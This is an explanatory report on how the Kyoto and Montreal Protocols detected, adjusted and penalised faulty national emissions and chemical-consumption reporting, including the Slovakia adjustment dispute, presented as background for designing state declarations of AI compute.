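# How the Kyoto and Montreal Protocols handled faulty national reporting, and what this implies for AI compute declarations

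## Two treaties that rely on countries reporting their own figures

The Kyoto and Montreal Protocols are environmental treaties that set numerical limits on what countries may emit, make or use. Kyoto, adopted in December 1997, limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2020. Montreal, adopted in September 1987, still limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its Kigali Amendment extended those limits to a family of refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Under both treaties, the evidence on whether a country has kept to its limit comes mainly from its own government, which compiles the figures and sends them to a secretariat.

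Governments sometimes report these figures late or incorrectly, and the two treaties have opposite procedures for dealing with this. Kyoto's ten-member enforcement branch could declare a country in non-compliance and suspend it from emissions trading. Montreal's Implementation Committee, made up of ten parties (member states), gathers information and makes recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties. The Meeting then decides how to encourage full compliance, "including measures to assist the party involved", according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance Procedure*.

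When a country's declaration is wrong, should the first response be a finding with consequences, or a request for an explanation with an offer of help? Other countries have relied on the figure and may have paid money because of it, which favours a finding. But many wrong figures are honest mistakes, and a small statistics office may correct them sooner with help than under a penalty. Whoever receives the figure has to choose a response before knowing whether the mistake was honest. The same choice would arise for AI compute, because an international agreement on AI would probably rely on compute declarations, meaning states' own reports of their AI chips, their data centres or how they use them.

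### Kyoto: emissions as a tradable quantity

Under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), industrialised countries are asked to adopt climate policies and report periodically. The Kyoto Protocol added individual emissions targets. It has 192 parties, according to the UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol*, but only 37 industrialised and formerly communist countries and the European Union had binding limits in the first commitment period, 2008–2012. They had to cut emissions to an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels.

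Targets varied widely by country. The UNFCCC's *Targets for the first commitment period* lists a cut of 8 per cent for most of Europe and 5 per cent for Croatia, no change for Russia and Ukraine, and an increase of 10 per cent for Iceland. The United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first period ended. Because so many large emitters were outside it, the treaty covered only about 18 per cent of global emissions, according to the European Commission.

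The second commitment period ran from 2013 to 2020, with a joint target of cutting emissions to at least 18 per cent below 1990 levels. The set of countries with targets changed somewhat, and Russia did not take a new one. The amendment that created the period entered into force on the period's last day, 31 December 2020. The second period's reporting rules, described in UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amounts* (2017), broadly continue those of the first.

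The central document is the inventory, a country's yearly account of its greenhouse gas emissions by source and gas. In the first period it covered six gases, including carbon dioxide, methane and sulphur hexafluoride, and sources such as power stations, cement works, cattle and landfills. Statisticians estimate most of its entries from other data, such as fuel sales. The institutions, staff and procedures that produce the inventory make up the national system, which each country with a target had to have in place by the end of 2006.

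Each inventory was due on 15 April and covered emissions from two calendar years earlier. Under the schedule in the UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amount* (November 2008), the inventory for 2008 was due in April 2010 and the one for 2012 in 2014. An error could therefore be two years old before anyone outside the country could see it.

Inventories fixed the limit as well as the emissions to compare with it. A country's assigned amount was the total it could emit over a whole commitment period. For the first period the formula was:

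assigned amount = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5

The base year was 1990 for most countries, though some formerly communist ones chose another. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year and had to cut by 8 per cent would have an assigned amount of 100 × 0.92 × 5, or 460 million tonnes, to spread over the five years as it liked. Before the period began, each country submitted an initial report with its base-year inventory and this calculation. Once outside reviewers had checked the report and the secretariat had recorded the result, the initial assigned amount was fixed for the period.

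The country then held its assigned amount in an electronic registry as Kyoto units, each a tradable permit for one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent (a measure that converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect). It could sell units to other countries with targets, buy theirs, or earn extra ones through emission-cutting projects abroad. After the review of the last inventory, all countries had another 100 days to trade and to finish retiring enough units to cover their emissions, which meant moving the units into a final account. A country that had emitted 470 million tonnes against an assigned amount of 460 million could still comply by buying 10 million units.

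Trading made an accurate inventory worth money. In 2009 Japan bought 30 million units from Ukraine in a deal that Ukraine valued at $375 million, or $12.50 a unit, according to the Electricity Forum's *Ukraine to sell carbon credits to Spain*. Governments were guarded about prices, but the International Business Times' *Governments keep hunting for cheap CO2 credits* reported that Poland had sold units to Ireland and the World Bank at around 10 euros each in December 2008, and that a broker had since heard of negotiations at 3 to 5 euros.

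The sellers were mostly formerly communist countries, whose industries had shrunk after 1990 and left them emitting far less than their targets permitted. The market analysts Point Carbon (2012) estimated Russia's surplus for the first period at 5.9 billion units, Ukraine's at 2.6 billion, Romania's at 669 million and Bulgaria's at 318 million. There were never enough buyers for nearly that many units. Still, Ukraine's prime minister hoped to raise $2 billion from such sales, and a government with plans like that stood to lose a lot of money if it could no longer trade. The UNFCCC lists Ukraine, Romania and Bulgaria among the countries whose cases came before the enforcement branch.

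A seller could gain from two opposite errors. If it understated its emissions in one year of the period by a million tonnes, it had a million extra units to sell, worth about 10 million euros at the Polish price. If it overstated its base year by a million tonnes under an 8 per cent reduction target, its assigned amount rose by 4.6 million units, worth about 46 million euros, because the formula multiplied the error. A UNFCCC draft decision stresses the importance of neither underestimating emissions nor overestimating those of the base year. Expert review teams could later replace a faulty figure with an adjustment, an estimate deliberately set against the country's interest.

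A buyer could not check the seller's factories and farms, and the room under a limit that it was paying for existed only if the seller's inventory was right. Kyoto therefore tied eligibility, the right to take part in trading and the project mechanisms, to the quality of reporting. A country needed a working national system, a registry and an acceptable annual inventory before it could trade, and it could lose eligibility if any of them fell short.

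Kyoto's accounts are now complete. The UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories and other information reported by Parties* (2024) records that trading between countries ended on 9 September 2023 and that 33 of the 35 final reports reached the secretariat by the 24 October deadline. All countries with targets ended the second period in compliance, according to the UNFCCC's *Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol* (2025). The central log that checked every transfer of units shut down on 31 March 2026.

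### Montreal: tonnes made, imported and exported

All 198 parties to the Montreal Protocol have limits on controlled substances, which are chemicals on the Protocol's lists, either pure or in a mixture. The lists include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once the standard refrigerants and aerosol propellants; halons, used in fire extinguishers; methyl bromide, a fumigant; hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced many CFCs; and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced HCFCs and don't harm ozone but do warm the climate. Only bulk chemicals count, so the gas inside an imported refrigerator is excluded.

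Every party to the Montreal Protocol must send yearly data under Article 7 to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty. The data cover production, imports and exports of each controlled substance, with separate entries for amounts destroyed or used as raw material. They are due by 30 September of the following year, though the parties have encouraged one another to report by 30 June. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) shows that every party has reported for every year from 1986 to 2023, and that by late August 2026 only Armenia had not yet reported for 2024.

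From these data the Secretariat works out each party's consumption, which is the main quantity the treaty limits:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A tonne of a chemical that enters the country and sits in a warehouse counts as consumption in the year it arrives, so nobody has to find out who used it or when. Production in this formula excludes what the country destroys and what its factories use up as feedstock, the raw material for another chemical. The Ozone Secretariat's *Data reporting instructions and guidelines* tell governments to report plain tonnes and leave these deductions to the Secretariat. The Secretariat also weights each substance by its ozone-depleting potential or, for HFCs, its global-warming potential, and adds up the substances in each group.

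Suppose a country makes 300 tonnes of a substance, uses 50 of them as feedstock and destroys 10. Its production is 240 tonnes. It imports 80 tonnes and exports 120, so its consumption is 240 + 80 − 120, or 200 tonnes. If the substance has an ozone-depleting potential of 0.5, that makes 100 weighted tonnes. Suppose the country's limit is also 100. If an official forgets to report an export shipment of 20 tonnes, consumption comes out at 110 and the country appears to have broken the treaty. If the official forgets an import shipment of the same size instead, consumption comes out at 90, which is within the limit, so the total gives no reason to check for an error.

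The limit is usually a percentage of a baseline, the past level from which a country's permitted amount is calculated. Baselines and deadlines are later for the 147 developing countries with low consumption per head, which the treaty calls Article 5 parties. For CFCs, the baseline is the average of 1995 to 1997 for Article 5 parties and the 1986 level for the other 51 parties. In 2025 an Article 5 party could still consume HCFCs at 32.5 per cent of its baseline, while other parties had phased out all but 0.5 per cent. Article 5 parties can also get money for the transition from the treaty's Multilateral Fund.

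Baselines rest on the same self-reported data, and a party may submit its best estimate where it has no actual figures. Mali reported consuming HFCs equivalent to 1,571,571 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, almost four times its limit of 399,935. But it has asked to revise the HFC data behind its baseline, from an average of about 80,000 tonnes a year for 2020–2022 to about 1.17 million. The rest of its baseline comes from older HCFC data and would not change, so the revision would raise the limit to roughly 1.49 million tonnes and remove most of the excess. A country might make this request because it had overlooked most of its imports or because it wanted a looser limit. Belize asked to cut its figure for 2021 from 1,137,903 tonnes to 112,035, which looks like an honest correction because it lowers Belize's own limit.

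The two treaties' procedures are hard to compare because they applied to different countries and different kinds of data. Kyoto required countries to report economy-wide emissions, but only covered countries that mostly had well-staffed statistics offices. Montreal requires much simpler data from nearly every state in the world, including very small and very poor ones. These differences could explain a gap in how well countries reported as easily as the way each treaty treated mistakes could.

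### Six kinds of reporting failure

The cases under both treaties fall into six kinds, though one case can belong to more than one.

- A report can be late. Twenty-eight of Montreal's 198 parties missed the September deadline for their 2024 data, and nearly all of them reported within the following year. Liechtenstein's case before Kyoto's enforcement branch also came from a missed administrative deadline.
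- A report can be missing, in whole or in part. Montreal's parties have had to remind one another to write a zero instead of leaving a cell blank, since a blank may mean that there was no trade or that nobody knows. Eight parties left blanks in their forms for 2024, and all eight cleared the matter up when the Secretariat asked.
- A report can be inaccurate. Mozambique first gave its HFC consumption for 2024 as 1,184,182 tonnes, far over its limit of 655,255, and then corrected it to 652,110. Eritrea was 17 tonnes over its limit on its first figure and 4 tonnes under on its second.
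- A report can come from a deficient system. Here the trouble lies in the staff, the data collection or the legal arrangements behind the figures, so that correcting this year's number does little for next year's. Greece and Bulgaria are the best-known examples under Kyoto.
- A report can follow a disputed rule. Croatia calculated its Kyoto baseline in a way that it believed it had a right to use, and the enforcement branch disagreed. Better measurement could not have settled that, because the argument was about law.
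- A report can hide a breach of the limit itself. A country that openly reports too much consumption, as Mali did, has a compliance problem but has told the secretariat about it. A false figure that keeps the total under the limit looks, on paper, just like a true one, and it takes evidence from outside the report, such as measurements of the air, to tell them apart.

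## How Kyoto reviewers found and corrected errors in national inventories

Every year, an expert review team of outside specialists checked each Kyoto inventory and could replace any figure the country failed to correct. Governments adopted the rules for this process in 2005, at their first meeting as parties to the Protocol, in decisions such as 19/CMP.1. The rules covered the office that compiled the figures, the reports it had to submit, the reviewers' questions, and how reviewers calculated replacement figures when the answers were inadequate.

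### What a country had to set up and send

Decision 19/CMP.1 required each country to put a single national body in charge of its inventory. The government had to decide who collected which data, write a plan for checking quality, and have a process for officially approving the inventory before it was submitted. The staff had to identify the key sources, those with a large influence on the country's total or its trend, and estimate how uncertain each entry was. They also had to archive the underlying data, give reviewers access to the archive, and answer their questions on time.

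The UNFCCC text uses "shall" for these duties and "should" for some others, such as having someone who had not worked on the inventory review it before submission. Only an unresolved problem with a "shall" rule could go to the Compliance Committee.

Decision 15/CMP.1 set out what countries had to send each year. The inventory consisted of a written report and a set of standard tables. Countries also had to send information on forests and other land, their registry's figures for Kyoto units held, bought, sold and retired, and an account of any changes to their national system. A country whose figures reviewers had previously adjusted also had to describe what it had done to improve them.

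Many entries in the tables are the product of two numbers, the activity data and the emission factor. For cattle, these are the number of animals and the methane one animal emits in a year. Reviewers could find fault with either number or with the method as a whole.

### A year of review

The UNFCCC secretariat chose each review team from a roster of experts, most of whom governments had nominated. Members served in a personal capacity and could not review a country if they were nationals of it or if it had nominated or funded them. Every team had two lead reviewers, one from an industrialised country and one from a developing country.

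Before the first commitment period, a team of experts visited each country to check its base-year inventory, the calculation of its assigned amount, its national system and its registry. After that, experts normally did the annual reviews without visiting, either working from home or meeting in one place. They still had to visit each country at least once during the period, though each visit required the country's consent.

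The timetable ran from the due date of 15 April. These are the latest dates for each step:

| Weeks after due date | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 May | Team drafts a report on whether the inventory is complete and in the right format |
| 6 | 27 May | Country's last chance to send corrections for that report |
| 10 | 24 June | Team finishes the report on completeness |
| 25 | 7 October | Team sends the country a list of all problems and marks those that would need an adjustment |
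| 31 | 18 November | Country replies, with revised estimates if the team has asked for them |
| 39 | 13 January | Team sends a draft review report, including any adjustments |
| 43 | 10 February | Country comments, and accepts or rejects the adjustments |
| 47 | 10 March | Team completes the final report |

A country whose language was not an official UN language could get up to four more weeks. This brought the maximum to 51 weeks, just under the one-year limit.

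The early check was largely computerised and picked up missing tables, missing gases and unexplained gaps. In the main review, reviewers compared the new figures with the country's earlier submissions, its activity data with outside sources where feasible, and its written report with its tables. They also checked whether the country had dealt with questions from previous review teams.

Reviewers classed faults as problems of transparency, consistency, comparability, completeness or accuracy. They could therefore fault a country for a correct number if it had not shown how it calculated that number. If a country did not supply the data needed to judge an estimate, reviewers had to assume that it had not followed the guidelines. A country that claimed its data were confidential had to give its legal grounds for protecting them, and then hand them over once the review team had promised to keep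 them secret.

The review team had to advise the country on how to fix each problem, and it did not escalate problems that the country fixed in time. If a problem with a mandatory requirement was still unresolved at the end of the review, the final report listed it as a question of implementation, and the Compliance Committee took it up.

### How an adjustment worked

An adjustment needed the committee only if the country rejected it. Article 5, paragraph 2, of the Protocol provides for adjustments, and decision 20/CMP.1 contains the method. Reviewers could adjust a figure only if the country's data were incomplete or departed from the inventory guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. They first had to give the country the chance to correct the figure.

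Reviewers first made a basic estimate, preferably using the IPCC's simplest standard method with the country's own statistics, or international ones if those were unusable or missing. Otherwise they could extend the trend from earlier years or, as a less preferred option, use an average rate from similar countries. Under the guidance, they were not to spend long searching for national data that the country had not given them. If only one component was wrong, such as an emission factor, they replaced only that component.

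They then multiplied the result by a conservativeness factor:

adjusted estimate = plain estimate × conservativeness factor

The factor raised emissions in a year of the commitment period and lowered them in the base year, so either way it cost the country units. Its size depended on how uncertain that kind of figure usually is:

| Uncertainty of the figure | Factor for a commitment-period year | Factor for the base year |
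|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Over 10% to 30% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Over 30% to 50% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Over 50% to 100% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Over 100% | 1.37 | 0.73 |

The amount of carbon dioxide released by burning a tonne of coal in a power station is well known, so when reviewers replaced that emission factor, they multiplied the new value by only 1.02. Methane from landfills is hard to estimate, so when they replaced the whole estimate, they multiplied the new one by 1.37.

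Suppose a country reports 50 million tonnes of emissions for one year of the period, of which 2 million are methane from landfills. Reviewers notice that the country left out its older landfills, and it does not send a better figure in time. They estimate the landfill methane at 3 million tonnes and multiply that by 1.37. The adjusted figure is 4.11 million tonnes, which raises the country's total to 52.11 million.

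If the true figure is 3 million tonnes, the country would have saved a million Kyoto units by reporting 2 million. Instead, it now has to cover 1.11 million tonnes more than it emitted. Poland reportedly sold units for 10 euros each in 2008. At that price, the country would have gained 10 million euros by underreporting, but now loses about 11 million.

The country would lose more if the adjustment applied to its base year. The adjusted figure would be 3 × 0.73, or 2.19 million tonnes, which is 0.81 million below the true figure. With a target of 8 per cent below the base year, that would reduce the assigned amount by 0.81 × 0.92 × 5, or about 3.7 million units. A base-year adjustment was also permanent once the assigned amount had been fixed. For a year of the commitment period, the country could submit a better estimate until it sent its inventory for 2012. If reviewers accepted that estimate,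 it replaced the adjustment, and the country would get its 1.11 million units back.

The calculation was the same whatever the reason for the error. Reviewers had to establish that the older landfills were missing, which they could do from the documents, but not whether an official had forgotten them or a minister had ordered them left out. The guidelines required them to refrain from political judgement. An adjustment could also never help the country. If the reviewers' calculation for a year of the period was lower than the country's own figure, the country's figure stood.

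The method had gaps. Adjustments came only after a country had a chance to correct its figures, so a government that deliberately underreported could correct them by 18 November and be no worse off than if it had been honest. The procedure removed the gain only from errors that reviewers found. The factors were also moderate, corresponding to the 75th percentile of the uncertainty range (the 25th for the base year), so if the ranges are right, true emissions would still exceed the adjusted figure in about one case in four.

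Another weakness was that reviewers depended on governments' own statistics. The guidance recommended international sources such as the International Energy Agency, but one criterion for choosing a source was that the countries had generated its data themselves. A government that falsified its fuel statistics might therefore have distorted the reviewers' replacement figure too.

### How much error a country could make and still trade

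An adjustment corrected the accounts, but a country with many reporting faults could also lose its eligibility for emissions trading. UNFCCC Decision 15/CMP.1 sets five limits, and a country that crossed any one of them failed the reporting requirement for eligibility.

One way a country could fail was to submit its inventory more than six weeks late, after 27 May. A shorter delay counted as an administrative slip, though it left the country less time to comment on the first check.

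A country also failed the eligibility test if it left out a source that had made up at least 7 per cent of its emissions in the last reviewed inventory that included it. It could leave out a smaller source and remain eligible, and reviewers would fill the gap with an adjustment.

To stay eligible, a country had to keep its adjusted total no more than 7 per cent above its submitted total in any year, and the yearly percentages could not add up to more than 20 over the period. A country could therefore stay within the yearly limit and still lose eligibility through repeated adjustments. Adjustments of 7 per cent every year would have crossed the cumulative limit in the third year, while adjustments of 4 per cent would have reached exactly 20 after five years, which was allowed.

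The last limit was for repeated faults. A country failed it if reviewers had to adjust the same key source three years running and that source made up at least 2 per cent of the country's emissions. The rule exempted a country that had asked the facilitative branch, the advisory half of the Compliance Committee, for help before 2008 and was receiving it.

In the landfill example, the adjustment adds 4.2 per cent to the country's total, well within the single-year limit. If the country made the same error every year, the percentages would add up to 21.1 after five years and it would lose its eligibility. But landfills make up 4 per cent of its reported emissions, so if they are a key source, it would have lost its eligibility after the third year under the rule on repeated faults.

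Forests and other land had a separate rule with a milder consequence. If the adjustment to an activity such as forest management exceeded half of the combined size of everything the country had reported under that activity, the country could not issue units for it in that year.

The adjusted figure went into the accounts whether or not the country kept its eligibility, so the country still had to find units for the extra tonnes. This made the 7 per cent tolerance less generous than it looks in a treaty that required an average cut of 5 per cent. A country could do a certain amount of poor work and stay eligible, provided that reviewers could correct the result.

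Eligibility also required a working national system, but the rules set no percentage threshold for deciding whether a system worked. Reviewers could therefore raise a serious question about a country even if its figures were nearly right.

### Slovakia disputes fourteen adjustments

In August 2011 a review team spent six days in Slovakia, checking the inventory the country had submitted that year. Slovakia sent revised estimates in October, but the team was not satisfied and recommended fourteen adjustments to the figures for 2008 and 2009. The UNFCCC's *Decision on a Disagreement Whether to Apply Adjustments to Inventories* (2012) gives the team's reasons.

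Nine of the adjustments were to road transport emissions. Slovakia had calculated these with a computer model called COPERT IV but had not explained the values it used. The review team formally based the adjustments on a lack of transparency, because it could not follow the calculation.

The other five concerned emissions of industrial gases from foam, aerosols, solvents and fire extinguishers, which Slovakia had marked as "not occurring". The team thought it highly possible that some did occur, because the products are common in most developed countries and reviewers knew of such emissions in neighbouring countries with similar economies.

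The adjustments were small. They raised Slovakia's total for 2008 by 396,000 tonnes, from 48.20 to 48.59 million, and its total for 2009 by about 350,000 tonnes, from 43.39 to 43.74 million. Each increase was 0.8 per cent, so together they used 1.6 of the 20 percentage points that the cumulative limit allowed.

Slovakia formally rejected the adjustments on 17 April 2012, according to the UNFCCC (2012). Disputes between a country and its reviewers about an adjustment went to the Compliance Committee, and its enforcement branch handled this case. The final review report reached the secretariat on 8 May, about three weeks past the one-year limit.

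The report also criticised Slovakia's national system. The UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2012) lists seven required functions that the team thought Slovakia did not fully perform, including data collection, quality control and answering reviewers on time. The team blamed weak leadership and a reliance on outside experts, who often got their data through personal contacts. It thought Slovakia should have reconciled its fuel data with national statistics before devoting scarce resources to detailed uncertainty analyses.

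The branch heard the case in Bonn on 10 and 11 July, with advice from two experts, one of whom had been on the review team. The experts said that the adjustments were insignificant in size and that Slovakia could have avoided them by answering the team's questions properly. After Slovakia explained the values in its transport model, the experts agreed that the nine transport adjustments were no longer necessary. Slovakia also objected that the team had ignored its national circumstances when adjusting the figures for industrial gases. The experts replied that such circumstances could be considered if a country explained them adequately, and Slovakia then accepted all five of these adjustments. On 14 July the branch dropped the transport adjustments and applied the five for industrial gases.

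Slovakia argued that it had already fixed the problems with its national system or that they were trivial. It asked the enforcement branch to drop the matter or pass it to the facilitative branch. The enforcement branch instead found a "partial operational impairment", which put Slovakia in non-compliance with the duty to have a national system but did not affect its eligibility. The branch confirmed this on 17 August and called for another visit to see whether Slovakia's improvements worked. Slovakia sent its first plan and progress report on 21 September, according to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012).

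The threat of an adjustment seems to have worked as an incentive, though slowly. Slovakia took almost eleven months from the start of the team's visit to explain its transport figures to the experts' satisfaction. The case also shows a drawback of adjusting figures for lack of transparency, since Slovakia had to go through a hearing before an international committee before its figures were accepted. The dispute involved only 0.8 per cent of emissions, so it is weak evidence of how the procedure would have handled an adjustment that a country had strong reason to contest. The UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol compliance procedure with respect to Kazakhstan* records that the branch later adjusted Kazakhstan's coking coal emissions for 2013 to 2015 over the country's objections.

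### Whether every country got the same review

Much of the Slovak case depended on one review team's judgement of what counted as an adequate explanation, and another team might have been satisfied sooner. This mattered for fairness because a country usually came before the enforcement branch only if its reviewers had listed a question of implementation.

Some of the rules were meant to keep reviews consistent. Lead reviewers served for two or three years and met to agree on common approaches, and the secretariat kept an archive of past adjustments so that teams could treat similar faults alike. But a team could depart from the standard factors if it thought the result was too harsh or too lenient, as long as it gave its reasons. The parties were wary of this freedom and asked the lead reviewers whether it needed limiting.

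The enforcement branch raised the issue of consistency in reviews in April 2008, just after deciding its first case. The full Compliance Committee took it up that October. According to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008), the committee praised the quality of the review reports but was concerned about inconsistent reviews, limited resources and a lack of available experts. It warned that these problems could seriously compromise the reviews it relied on. Some reviews had already exceeded the twelve-month limit. The report on the European Community's first submission took almost fourteen months, and the one on Canada's took almost thirteen.

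Four years later, the committee's draft report for 2012 still listed review consistency and the shortage of experts as matters to watch. In 2015 the parties updated the rules on review and adjustments for the second commitment period and adopted a decision on training reviewers, according to the UNFCCC's list of that year's decisions. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often two review teams would have reached different conclusions about the same inventory, or of how many errors the teams missed.

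## How the enforcement branch decided cases and what it could impose

When a review team listed a question of implementation, the Compliance Committee had to decide whether the country had broken a rule and what the consequences should be. Its procedure is in the UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), usually cited as decision 27/CMP.1. Negotiators finished the text in Marrakesh in November 2001, and governments adopted it in December 2005, once the Protocol was in force.

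### The members and their votes

Governments elected ten people to the enforcement branch and ten to the facilitative branch, with an alternate for each member. Members served in a personal capacity and swore an oath to be impartial. Those on the enforcement branch needed legal experience.

Each branch had ten members: one from each of the UN's five regional groups, one from the small island states, two from industrialised countries and two from developing countries. This usually gave developing countries six of the ten seats, although only industrialised countries could come before the enforcement branch. Wiser's *Report to CAN on Compliance Section of Marrakech Accords* (2001), written for environmental groups, called this a dramatic victory for developing countries. The opposing group, including Japan, Canada, Russia and Australia, had wanted an outright majority for industrialised countries.

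The voting rule protected industrialised countries. The enforcement branch had to try for consensus first. If that failed, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes cast, including a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of those from developing countries. With all ten members voting, eight votes met the three-quarters rule. But if four members came from industrialised countries, any two of them could block a decision, because the other two were not a majority. It took three members from developing countries to do the same.

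### From a question to a final decision

Countries, as well as review teams, could raise questions. A country could raise one about itself, or about another country if it supplied corroborating information. According to Wiser, Australia and Russia tried and failed to delete the right to bring a question against another country.

The committee's bureau, made up of the chairs and vice-chairs of the two branches, decided which branch should take the question. The UNFCCC's *Rules of procedure of the Compliance Committee of the Kyoto Protocol* (2022) set a seven-day limit for this decision.

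The enforcement branch then made a preliminary examination. It dropped any question that lacked sufficient information, had no basis in the Protocol's requirements, or was "de minimis or ill-founded" (trivial or without merit). Questions that countries raised about themselves were exempt. The decision sets no figure for what counts as trivial, so members had to judge for themselves.

If the branch went ahead, it notified the country, which could send a written defence and request a hearing. Hearings were public unless the branch decided otherwise. The country could bring its own experts, and the branch could consult others after defining the question for them to answer. Environmental groups and international organisations could submit factual and technical information. The country had the right to see and comment on everything the branch considered, but its representatives had to leave while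 members deliberated.

The branch next adopted either a preliminary finding of non-compliance or a decision not to proceed, and gave its reasons. Canada's case, which concerned a missing national registry, ended in June 2008 with a decision not to proceed, according to the Climate Litigation Database. A country that received a preliminary finding could make a further submission. If it did not, the branch had to confirm the finding at once. Otherwise, the branch considered the new arguments and stated in a final decision which parts of the finding, if any, it confirmed.

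There were two timetables:

| Step | Ordinary procedure | Expedited procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary examination | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Country's written submission | 10 weeks from notification | 4 weeks from notification |
| Country's request for a hearing | 10 weeks from notification | 2 weeks from notification |
| Hearing | 4 weeks from the request or submission, whichever is later | 2 weeks from the request or submission, whichever is later |
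| Preliminary finding | 4 weeks from the submission or hearing, or 14 weeks from notification if there is no submission, whichever is latest | 6 weeks from notification or 2 weeks from the hearing, whichever is shorter |
| Country's further submission | 10 weeks from the preliminary finding | 4 weeks from the preliminary finding |
| Final decision | 4 weeks from the further submission | 2 weeks from the further submission |

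An ordinary case could take 36 weeks and an expedited one 15, including the week for allocation but not the time taken to deliver documents. The branch could extend the ordinary deadlines if a case warranted it.

The expedited procedure applied to questions about eligibility, and so to most serious reporting problems. Speed mattered because a country that was already trading could keep selling units until the final decision. The branch kept close to the timetable in its first case, against Greece. Based on the dates in the UNFCCC's annual report for 2008, the case took 108 days, or just over 15 weeks.

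Disputes over adjustments had a separate twelve-week limit. In 2013, the year after the Slovak case, governments added detailed rules for these disputes. The rules allowed a country to end a dispute at any time before the decision by accepting the reviewers' figures, as Slovakia had done for five of its fourteen adjustments.

### What the branch could impose

The consequences depended on which kind of rule the country had broken:

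| Breach | Consequences | What the country had to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty national system, inventory or accounting of units | Declaration of non-compliance; a plan to fix the problem | Carry out the plan within 12 months and report on progress |
| Failure to meet an eligibility requirement | Suspension from the mechanisms concerned | Show that the problem no longer existed |
| Emissions above the assigned amount, after trading | Declaration of non-compliance; deduction of 1.3 times the excess from the next period's assigned amount; a compliance action plan; a bar on selling units | Show that it would meet its next target, or had met it |

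One faulty inventory could lead to both a declaration and a suspension. The country then had three months to submit a plan that analysed the causes of the failure, listed remedies and gave a timetable. The branch had to judge whether the plan would solve the problem if carried out, and aimed to do so within four weeks.

Japan wanted to delete or weaken the requirement for a plan, according to Wiser, and it won two concessions. Countries had to report progress at "regular" intervals instead of every quarter, and the final rules dropped a proposal to let the branch apply further consequences after reading those reports. The rules therefore set no additional penalty for neglecting a plan, though a suspended country still had to fix the problem before it could trade again.

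Suspension had no fixed length. A country could ask for its eligibility to be restored, either through a review team or directly from the branch. If a review team reported that the problem had been resolved, the branch had to restore eligibility unless it disagreed. *EC Compliance with the International Climate Regime*, a book chapter on European obligations, notes that a country could lose access to one mechanism and keep another, depending on which requirement it had failed.

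How much a country stood to lose from a suspension depended on how much it traded emissions units. A large seller such as Ukraine had much to lose, but a country that neither bought nor sold units would have lost little except its reputation.

Countries that needed to buy units faced a different danger. Suspension for poor reporting could push them over their emissions limit, because a suspended country could not use the final 100 days of trading. Suppose a country has emitted 470 million tonnes against an assigned amount of 460 million and plans to buy 10 million units. If it is still suspended for a poor inventory when the 100 days end, it can't buy them, so it exceeds its limit by 10 million tonnes and loses 13 million units from the next period.

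The extra 30 per cent was meant to discourage countries from putting off emission cuts until the next period. However, the deduction only worked if the country had a target in that period. Russia took no target for the second period, so there would have been nothing to deduct an excess from. The same would have been true of any country that exceeded its second-period limit, because no third period followed. The branch could not impose fines, and the rules did not provide for trade sanctions.

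### Whether the reason for a failure mattered

Under decision 27/CMP.1, the enforcement branch had to determine whether a country was "not in compliance" with its emissions target, the reporting requirements or the eligibility requirements. That part of the text does not mention intent, negligence or good faith, so a finding, like an adjustment, was the same whether an official had forgotten a country's older landfills or a minister had ordered them left out of the inventory.

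The reason for a failure is relevant only to the consequences. Article 18 of the Protocol required governments to list possible consequences, taking into account the "cause, type, degree and frequency" of a country's failure. That list, in section XV of decision 27/CMP.1, repeats the phrase for reporting failures but requires the branch to apply both the declaration and the plan. The most natural reading is therefore that the cause could affect what the plan contained and how long the country had to write it. For example, an office that forgot to report something might need a better checklist, while a government that ordered the omission might need to give its statisticians more independence.

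The text doesn't repeat the phrase for suspension. The branch had to suspend any country it found to have failed an eligibility requirement. A country could therefore lose its trading rights over an honest mistake if it was large enough, while a deliberate understatement might not lead to suspension if it stayed below the numerical limits. Reinstatement depended on whether the problem still existed, so a government that had lied could return to the market as soon as its reports were in order. The deduction for excess emissions was also 1.3 times the excess, whatever the reason.

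The enforcement branch had some discretion to refer a question to the facilitative branch "where appropriate". The text sets no test for this, so members could have taken good faith into account. Slovakia asked for a referral but did not get one. The branch could also consider how serious a defect was, as it did when it chose not to suspend Slovakia's eligibility.

Intent could not change a finding or the size of a deduction, and the text gave it no role in suspension. At most, it could influence the plan or the choice of branch. This made quick decisions possible, because proving what a minister had ordered would require evidence from inside the government and probably take far more than 15 weeks. It also suited a market, since buyers needed protection from bad figures whatever the cause. But the rules did little to deter deliberate falsification, because a government that falsified its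 figures faced no heavier penalty than one that made a mistake.

The committee had to take account of any flexibility that the Kyoto parties, at their joint meeting, had granted to the formerly communist countries in transition to a market economy. The branch could not grant this flexibility itself. Under Article 3, paragraph 6, of the Protocol, it could apply to reporting duties but not to the emissions targets in the same article. The allowance was for these countries as a group, and a country did not have to show that it had acted in good faith. Croatia's case was partly a dispute about how far the flexibility went.

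### Appeals and the dispute over binding consequences

A country could appeal a decision to the meeting of the Kyoto parties only if the decision concerned its emissions target. It had to appeal within 45 days and could argue only that it had been denied due process. The parties could override the decision by a three-quarters majority, but they had to send the case back to the branch instead of deciding it themselves. The branch's decision stood during the appeal, as the European Union had insisted.

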